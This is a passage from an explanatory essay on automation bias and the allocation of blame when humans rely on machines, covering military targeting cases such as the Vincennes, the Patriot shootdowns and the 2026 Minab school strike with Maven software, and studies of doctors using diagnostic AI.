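| The machine gets the blame | People treat the machine as the culprit and stop looking for whoever built it or chose to use it | Lufthansa's attempt to blame its booking system for higher fares |

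## Trust and blame in armed forces

Courts rarely divide the blame for a military accident as the Miami jury did for a car crash. The armed force that used the machine usually investigates itself. Its investigators can use recordings of what the computer showed and what the crew said, but they may also protect the force's reputation. Inquiries into two older accidents suggest that a crew can kill the wrong people by trusting a machine too much or by paying too little attention to it.

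### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) calls automation bias a primary cause. By her account, the ship's Aegis combat system marked the airliner with a fighter jet's icon, and the crew fired even though other data contradicted the icon.

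The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reached a different conclusion. Aegis had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. A sailor had also picked up a military code, possibly from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left, and the crew came to believe they were facing an F-14 fighter. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. Fogarty thought stress and a fixed expectation of attack may have led them to distort what their instruments showed.

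The two accounts differ on whether the mistaken identification came from Aegis or from a sailor whom the others believed. If it came from Aegis, the crew relied on incorrect output from the machine. If it came from a sailor, they trusted a colleague too much and the machine too little, since Aegis's altitude readings could have saved the airliner. The inquiry had the ship's recordings, so its account is probably more accurate on this point.

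The displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in the command centre did not show altitude, so an officer had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty's inquiry recommended improving how altitude was displayed, but it found that Aegis had worked as designed and recommended no disciplinary action. This finding did not clear the people who had decided what the screens would show, because a system can work as designed and still be badly designed.

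A bad display can cause an accident even when no one trusts the machine too much, and more scepticism does not help a sailor who cannot tell what the screen means. Crootof mentions the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, where a confusing navigation interface led to an accident that killed ten sailors in 2017.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The computer was wrong in the Patriot cases. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing its two crew, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, killing its pilot. Cummings misdates these shootdowns.

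The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado found several failures. The computer classed the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, because its flight path met very general criteria covering such missiles worldwide. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had poor information about what else was in the air. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than the threats they would meet in Iraq or spotting false alarms.

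The crew therefore had poor information and poor training. It is harder to say whether they also overtrusted the computer, because they had little evidence of how often it made this mistake. They could have waited, and the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

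The people who planned the deployment had more time and better evidence than the crew. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions near some 60 Patriot batteries, creating millions of opportunities for a friendly aircraft to be misjudged. Like the defence ministry that plans 5,000 missions, the planners could have expected even a very rare mistake to happen somewhere and arranged a better safeguard than a crew with a minute to decide.

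### Who defers and who holds back

These accidents involved a few crews in unusual conditions. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a much larger group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones and then identified a series of them. After giving a first answer, they could receive advice from either a human analyst or an AI system before giving a final one. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent they said the adviser was, and measured how often participants changed their answers.

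People with the least experience and knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected how often people switched.

This suggests that a short course on AI could make an operator worse at supervising it, by replacing her caution with unjustified confidence. But the researchers could not assign knowledge of AI at random, so something else about those who knew a little may explain the result. The participants were also members of the public, who had no training in air defence and risked nothing by being wrong.

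Officers often seem more reserved. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer who studies military technology, surveyed officers at American war colleges and found that their trust was conditional. For example, they were more willing to trust AI that worked under human oversight. In the experiment by Logg and colleagues, the seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which made their forecasts worse.

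Only the second of these results clearly shows undertrust, because it compares the officials' caution with how good the advice was. An officer who distrusts an AI weapon untested in combat may have calibrated trust. Survey attitudes also may not predict what staff do in a war, when a system is already running and commanders want a long list of targets by morning.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during the school day. A preliminary American military inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike. Fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States was the only country in the war known to have them.

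Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to at least 175. Iranian officials gave the lower figure, which includes 120 children and 26 teachers, as Yeung (2026) reports in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a legal human rights organisation, gave the higher figure in a March statement. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, spent months checking identities. It named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and put the total between 157 and 168, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

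The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that it became separate from the base between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school also had an online presence for years.

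Accounts of the strike differ. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations fact-finding mission as saying that two cruise missiles hit the school. Just Security describes three strikes on the compound, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had reportedly moved the children after the first. The Associated Press could not establish how many missiles hit the school. The sequence matters for blame because someone who launched another missile after the first had landed might have had a chance to stop. If the crew had programmed all the missiles in advance, no one had that chance, but someone had chosen to attack in a way that left no time to look again.

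### From Iran to AI to the analysts

President Trump initially blamed Iran, although it has no Tomahawks. That summer he told reporters that missiles had been "flying all over the place" and that he did not think the United States was responsible.

Critics rushed to blame AI in the days after the deadly strike on a school in Iran, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They had reasons to suspect it. Earlier reports had linked Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to the American operation to capture Venezuela's president. Anthropic had also quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon shortly before the strike, after telling it that Claude was not reliable enough to use with autonomous weapons. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how extensively the armed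 forces had used AI in Iran.

On 18 March, Albergotti reported that people were to blame instead. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign said the compound had probably been on a target list that American analysts had built over decades. The analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images, or had not recorded them in the database. Albergotti argued AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than analysts can, and even a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Six days later, however, Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

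According to later reports, one analyst had noticed the school, which complicates the story about careless analysts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises an investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*, which found that an analyst had flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official database of targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. An American official likewise told the Associated Press that the people who prepared the targets did not know the building was a school.

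This moves the blame towards the people responsible for the databases. The main one dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office had warned of problems in 2020. But Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. American procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that it is still unclear whether anyone vetted the school as a target.

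Other sources blamed decisions by senior leaders. Hegseth had shrunk a Pentagon office for protecting civilians, which stopped its work updating the lists of schools, hospitals and mosques that American forces must not strike. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date. Bryant may be inclined to think his former office would have made a difference, but its job was to prevent this kind of mistake.

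### What Maven may have added

In September, a Bloomberg investigation again drew attention to the role of Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. Bloomberg's findings, as summarised by EconoTimes, came from people involved in the military's internal review. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, placed too much confidence in such recommendations. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this lack of assessment to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

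If this is accurate, the March story was right that people had left a false record in the database, but wrong to treat this as ruling out a role for AI. Maven did not create the false record, but Just Security suggested that such software could have "laundered" the old mistake by making an outdated label look like the result of careful analysis.

An officer who tries to check such a recommendation may have the same problem as the nurse who relies on the same faulty monitor as her program. If Maven took the site's label from the target database and the officer looks the site up there, the labels will match even when they are wrong. She would need a source with different errors, such as a recent photograph, a map, or the analyst's note.

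Those sources existed, so staff who never looked at them might have shown automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it. But their definition excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload, and Maven also changed the workload. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut some work on target lists from hours to minutes. According to The Decoder, the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

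Planners can still check a long list of sites carefully. If an independent check of one fixed site takes an hour, which is only a guess, 125 people could check 1,000 sites in one eight-hour day. Crootof writes that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm before the current administration eliminated those positions, though not all of them did this kind of work. But the school had stood there for a decade, and the planners had far longer than the one minute the Patriot crew had.

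The checks would also have been worth making. Suppose one record in 1,000 is for a site that is actually a school, where a strike would kill 150 people, and a check would always reveal this. Each check then saves 0.15 lives on average, or about one life for every seven hours of work. Even if the rate were a hundred times lower, saving one life would take about four months of one officer's time, which costs little compared with the missiles.

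Minab is evidence of overtrust if Bloomberg's sources are right. The sources are anonymous, however, and describe a review that the public cannot read. Staff who say that colleagues relied on the software too much may be correct, but they may also prefer that explanation to one that blames their own checks. None of these reports describes how responsible the staff felt, so Minab is not evidence that Maven acted as a moral buffer.

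It is also unclear how much the final human decision mattered. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call. Bloomberg likewise described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that it had ordered the attack. But if a person approves a target using only the information that led the software to recommend it, her approval adds little protection. Witnesses also warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

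### Who knew enough to be guilty

The UN mission published its findings in September and concluded that the strike was a war crime. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), it found that American forces had acted on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission found no evidence that the school had been used for military purposes. It considered the failure to update the intelligence worse than simple negligence because the United States had acted recklessly, "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

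In news reports of the finding, Yeung quotes the offence as "launching indiscriminate attacks", while EconoTimes quotes it as making a civilian object the object of an attack. The report about a commander adds to the American accounts of a stale label because, if planners thought a particular person was in the building, they had a further reason to look closely at who else was there. An American official dismissed the UN report as not credible.

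Just Security had earlier been more cautious about criminal guilt. It argued that the strike broke the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, but that a war crime under the International Criminal Court's treaty requires intent and knowledge. Nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school, so even gross negligence would not meet that standard.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as a guilty state of mind and partly about whose mind it is. The analyst's note means that the United States had the information somewhere in its systems, but the officer who approved the strike may not have had it. She could still have been reckless if she knew that records of this kind were often years out of date and approved the target anyway. A commander who knew this and allowed strikes without further checks could be more to blame than she.

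According to Just Security, a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law is more realistic. The charge requires that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to carry it out, even through negligence. But it applies only to uniformed members of the armed forces, so a targeting officer could face a court martial for not checking a record, while the civilian leaders who cut the staff responsible for such checks could not. Crootof adds that military contractors are generally protected from liability for defective products. The family of the young woman killed in Key Largo could argue in their case that Tesla shared the fault, but families in Minab would have little chance of doing the same with the maker of Maven.

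The law may therefore create a moral crumple zone even if investigators are fair. An officer who neglected a check would deserve some blame, but she might be the only person prosecutors could charge.

The Pentagon's inquiry could show who knew what, but the Pentagon had not published it by 23 October. The inquiry began in March and included interviews with people involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections in November. In 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

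### Two convenient explanations

Saying "the AI did it" is convenient for everyone who chose the target, approved it or decided how to use Maven, but it treats a recommendation as a decision. It also hides that the software seems to have repeated a mistake people had left in a database for years, which is the most important fact in the public record. Crootof warned in April that if investigators confirmed a role for AI, it would be tempting but wrong to blame the technology instead of the targeting process.

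Blaming "human error" sounds more demanding than blaming the machine but can excuse just as many people. In March, the phrase mostly referred to analysts who had overlooked a school. That placed no blame on the software, its maker or the leaders who wanted more targets sooner, and it was unfair to the analyst who had noticed the school. Errors by the people who design, buy and set the pace of targeting systems are human errors too, but readers usually take the phrase to mean that someone at a desk missed something.

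One way to compare the explanations is to ask what would have happened without each failure. With a correct record, Maven would probably not have recommended the school, and the staff's trust in it would have done no harm. A specialist who looked for civilians at the site would probably have found the school, because it was visible in ordinary satellite images and online. Without Maven, the outcome is less certain. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because planners used an outdated map, so a false record can cause a disaster without any AI. But a slower process might have left the school off the first day's list or given someone time to ask about it.

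On the evidence so far, the false record and the missing check therefore explain more of what happened than the software does. But the most junior people do not necessarily deserve most of the blame. If the reports are right, senior officials cut the staff who checked for civilians, knew or should have known that the no-strike lists were out of date, and used software that produced targets much faster than before. They had months to see where this would lead, while an officer working through the list on the first morning of a war had much less time and could not hire anyone to help her.

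Trust links these failures because the faster a system produces recommendations, the more its users have to rely on it, unless someone adds checks. A commander who demands speed and removes the checks has in effect decided how much the staff will trust the machine, whatever they have read in their training manual about questioning it.

### Could automation spare civilians?

Automation could still reduce civilian deaths. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. As special operations forces harmed civilians less often, more of their missions also succeeded. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI for this purpose. After Minab, targeting experts proposed automatically comparing target lists with public maps and flagging discrepancies for a person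 to review. This check might have flagged the school, and it would use a source independent of the military database.

Albergotti compares military AI with driverless cars, which can be safer overall even though their accidents receive more attention. The comparison is a fair warning against judging a system by one strike. But a safer car mostly replaces a journey that someone would have made anyway, while targeting software can increase the number of strikes, as Albergotti also points out. If 2% of 1,000 strikes wrongly hit civilians, there will be 20 such strikes. If software halves the rate to 1% but makes 3,000 strikes possible, there will be 30, and the army could still truthfully report that it had halved its error rate.

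There is also little public evidence that Maven has made strikes more accurate. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi examined the early use of its algorithms in Somalia, which began in December 2017, and found no evidence that they had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased afterwards, but Maven may not have caused the increase, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier that year. A person involved in introducing Maven there described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, so the results may be a poor guide to how the software performs under stricter rules.

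Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which the software apparently worked as intended. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, Barakat, the men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died, and Barakat lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review.

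Detecting a vehicle does not identify the people in it. Maven could be very good at detecting vehicles and still lead to more civilian deaths if commanders treat a detection as a sign of hostility. To find out whether it saves lives overall, researchers would need to compare similar strikes made with and without it. They cannot do so because the number of strikes in which Maven's algorithms played a part in those earlier wars remains classified.

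## Trust and blame in healthcare

Researchers can give doctors a machine's advice on patients whose diagnosis is known, with deliberate mistakes added, and see who notices them, whereas they cannot compare similar military strikes made with and without Maven. Hospitals relied on computers long before anyone ran such experiments. The Therac-25 radiation machine kept injuring patients for a year and a half, partly because its users did not suspect it was at fault.

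### The Therac-25

The six overdoses by the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine took place between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes one in Hamilton, Ontario, where the machine stopped during a treatment and displayed a message that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, the usual response to the machine's frequent minor faults, and did so again after each stop until the fifth, when the machine locked. By then the patient had received a huge overdose.

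After this accident, the manufacturer modified its machines, including one in Yakima, Washington. That December a woman treated there developed red stripes across her hip, and the hospital kept treating her with the same machine. When the staff asked the manufacturer about the stripes, it replied that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused them. Nobody acknowledged the malfunction until investigators understood later accidents.

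The Hamilton operator believed the machine's dose display and dismissed its fault messages, trusting the machine too much in the first case and too little in the second. Both responses were understandable, since the operator had no other way to measure the dose and the messages had rarely meant anything serious.

The manufacturer had less excuse. According to Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the company's first safety analysis left out the software, although safety depended almost entirely on it, and when problems began, the company's investigators looked only at the hardware. The hospitals trusted safety assurances from a company that had not checked the software. We can't divide the blame within the company precisely, because there was never an official investigation and, as Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*, only partial information exists about how the company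 developed and tested the software.

The Therac-25's users thought of it as either working or broken. But a diagnostic program is wrong about some patients even when it is working properly, so the doctor's job includes noticing when it is wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

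| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the most experienced group did better. The other groups misjudged most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, but also about a fifth of those with right ones.

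These figures do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system when there was none, and that the error rate of 30% was high.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer study that tracked readers' eye movements. The share of cancers a typical reader caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was nothing to find. Readers were also less likely to look at the cancers, and looked at them more briefly. This looks like weak automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues define it.

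Language models give reasons as well as answers, which could help doctors catch mistakes or make the mistakes more convincing. In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice if they wanted to. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first-choice diagnosis was right 76% of the time in the group with altered advice, compared with 90.5% in the group with unaltered advice. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 29 percentage points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on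 those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

The course clearly did not make these physicians immune. It may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

How a model presents its advice also seems to affect how doctors use it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Advice with step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with no advice, while a ranked list of five possible diagnoses made no clear difference. When the model's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong answer 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% of the time for those who saw the reasoning.

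That comparison is rough, because GPT-4's top answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it produced a list but in only four when it reasoned step by step. Those seven may also have included cases that the radiologists would have misjudged in the same way by themselves. Whether the model's explanation was right had little effect on whether the radiologists followed its diagnosis, which suggests that they were not checking the reasoning carefully.

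Physicians can also keep trusting a machine after seeing evidence against it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Although the physicians learned each patient's result immediately, they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50.

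Some of this was reasonable. With 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, a physician could easily see recovery rates differ by 14 percentage points by luck alone, and could not rule out a modest real difference. But in a second experiment the drug did nothing for anyone, and the physicians failed to notice that either. Because they gave the drug so often, they also saw fewer patients recover without it, and those recoveries were the evidence they needed.

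Doctors do not always defer to a machine. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again with a language model's help. In 1,680 assisted diagnoses, they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. All the physicians were of intermediate or senior rank, and they did both rounds on the same day, so they may have remembered their first answers and felt committed to them.

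### Right advice that doctors turned down

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both kinds of mistake. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer exam-style questions, first alone and then after seeing a program's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

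They accepted 64% of the right advice that contradicted a wrong answer of their own, and kept 65% of their right answers when the program was wrong. In the notation of the nurse example, *a* and *b* add up to 1.29. The people who judged hotel reviews managed only 1.02 to 1.08, so these physicians were much better at telling good advice from bad. They did it largely by judging whether the citations supported the program's answer:

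| Did any citation seem to support the answer? | Accepted right advice | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 | 8 of 23 |
| No | 17 of 50 | 23 of 25 |

In 15 of 23 cases, a citation that seemed to support a wrong answer persuaded physicians to abandon a right one. Chanda and colleagues emphasise the other 8 cases, but the 15 are a real danger because a language model can attach a relevant-looking source to almost anything.

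But the same figures show that the physicians made more errors by trusting the program too little than by trusting it too much. When a citation seemed supportive, the program was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the table, so following it was usually sensible. When none did, it was right in 50 of 75, and the physicians rejected 33 of those right answers. Altogether, they kept a wrong answer when the program was right 61 times, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 17 times. The program alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it.

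Radiologists made a similar mistake in a larger experiment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, measured by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists. Seeing its estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used, so they had something to add to its estimates.

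The radiologists moved towards the AI's estimates, but not far enough. Giving an accurate source too little weight reduces its benefit, but can't explain why the AI made them perform worse in some cases, mainly when it was uncertain or they were already confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a second error, in which the radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray.

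Suppose 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, and a certain shadow is four times as common in people who have it. Seeing the shadow raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If the AI flags the X-ray because of the same shadow, the probability is still 31%. A radiologist who counts the flag as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16:9, or 64%. In practice, an AI will usually have detected something she did not, so the correct probability is somewhere between 31% and 64%.

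Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's assessments with their own more effectively. Their AI is a 2019 model. As machines improve, the argument for letting them decide alone becomes stronger, but so does the objection that nobody would be there to answer for a mistake.

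### Alerts in a working hospital

Doctors in an experiment know that no patient depends on them, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied real decisions about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that kills more than 30% of patients if untreated. An American hospital system introduced a program that moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert. The study covered 389 radiologists and more than 117,000 scans.

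Radiologists agreed with the program 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% by the second.

The fall could mean that radiologists undertrusted the program at first and learned from experience that its flags were usually right. It could also mean that they stopped checking, the gradual slide Cummings feared with the APACHE score. We could tell which only if we knew how many of the rejected flags were real clots. Similar programs averaged 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity in published tests. If one scan in six showed a clot, about 44% of such a program's flags would be false, and a radiologist who accepted 88% of them would be accepting too many. But this program may be much better than average.

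Patient deaths did not change noticeably, although each radiologist was reading almost twice as many of these scans per month. That is reassuring, but death rates are a crude measure of whether radiologists read scans correctly. Follow-up scans are also inconclusive. In cases where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the program did not flag, the radiologist and the program agreed that there was no clot on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. This could mean that the first diagnosis was wrong or that the treatment worked.

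Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. Unless their patients were very different, some must have trusted the program too much or too little. Those who looked at a moderate share of the alerts in detail agreed with the program 91% of the time, compared with 81% for both those who examined very few and those who examined many. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who examined very few were ignoring the program and those who examined many were checking it.

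### Working without the machine

A doctor can catch a machine's mistakes only if she can still do the job herself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors lose that ability. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. They compared more than 1,400 colonoscopies that experienced endoscopists did without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after.

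The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this drop, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than AI could still have caused it, because the researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, and tired or hurried endoscopists may miss more. The patients may also have differed, since the analysis accounted for age and sex but not necessarily for everything that makes an adenoma likely.

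Even if AI was the cause, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to waiting for the AI's highlights and searched less actively when there were none. That would matter just as much to a patient whose adenoma they missed, but changing the habit might fix the problem faster than retraining.

The loss of skill also has to be weighed against what AI adds. Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* mentions numerous trials in which endoscopists found more adenomas while using AI. Suppose that, compared with before a clinic adopted AI, its endoscopists find adenomas in eight more patients per hundred when it is on and six fewer when it is off. Overall detection improves if the clinic uses AI for more than about 43% of its patients. A clinic that uses it for everyone would hardly notice the lost skill until the system failed,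 or until the AI overlooked an adenoma that the endoscopist would once have seen. The endoscopist would deserve less blame for missing it than the managers who made AI routine and never tested whether their staff could still work without it.

### More cancers found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can help despite these problems. It reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. Usually, two radiologists then read the high-risk mammograms and one read the rest. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that it cut the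 radiologists' reading by 44%.

Those percentages are easy to misread because most of the improvement came from finding extra cancers at screening. The cancers counted as undetected were those that came to light before the next screening. They were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. If the ordinary group had 100 cancers, with 74 found at screening and 26 later, the AI group would have had about 23 later cancers. To reach 80.5%, its screening must have found about 95, or about 21 more than ordinary screening. Many of these extra cancers may be dangerous tumours caught early, but some may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, and treating those would do more harm than good.

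Radiologists in the trial may well have followed some wrong suggestions, as those in the mammography experiments did, but screening as a whole still did better. The program also determined how much human attention each mammogram received, which may have helped. This is close to what Agarwal and colleagues recommend, except that a radiologist still read every image and could answer for the result.

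### Surgical and care robots

Most robots in operating theatres have little autonomy. With the widely used da Vinci system, a surgeon at a console controls every movement of the instruments. Some orthopaedic robots cut bone along a plan the surgeon has approved, and the surgeon can stop them. In 2025, however, engineers at Johns Hopkins University reported that an experimental robot had completed part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs without a person steering it. Robots in care homes mostly provide company or carry things, so they have far less opportunity to hurt someone than Porter's imaginary robot, which helps frail residents stand up.

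A surgeon who steers a robot's every cut is responsible for those cuts in the ordinary way, unless the robot malfunctions. If the robot follows an approved plan, the surgeon is responsible for the plan and for watching the robot, while the manufacturer is responsible for how accurately it cuts. Something like Matthias's responsibility gap becomes possible only when the robot chooses its own movements.

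Most evidence about patients' trust comes from asking people to imagine an operation. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for an experiment on how Romanian adults feel about giving AI increasing control over facial surgery, summarises earlier research which found that people's reluctance about AI depends partly on how much control a human keeps. Reluctance is strongest for decisions that are subjective, have serious consequences or involve the body, and facial surgery fits all three descriptions. Patients and staff both say they care about reliability and accountability, but when AI-assisted care goes wrong, the public mostly holds the physician responsible, while physicians more often point to developers and institutions.

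### What jurors punish

In the United States, members of the public on a jury often decide whether a doctor was negligent. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and was being sued. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

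| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

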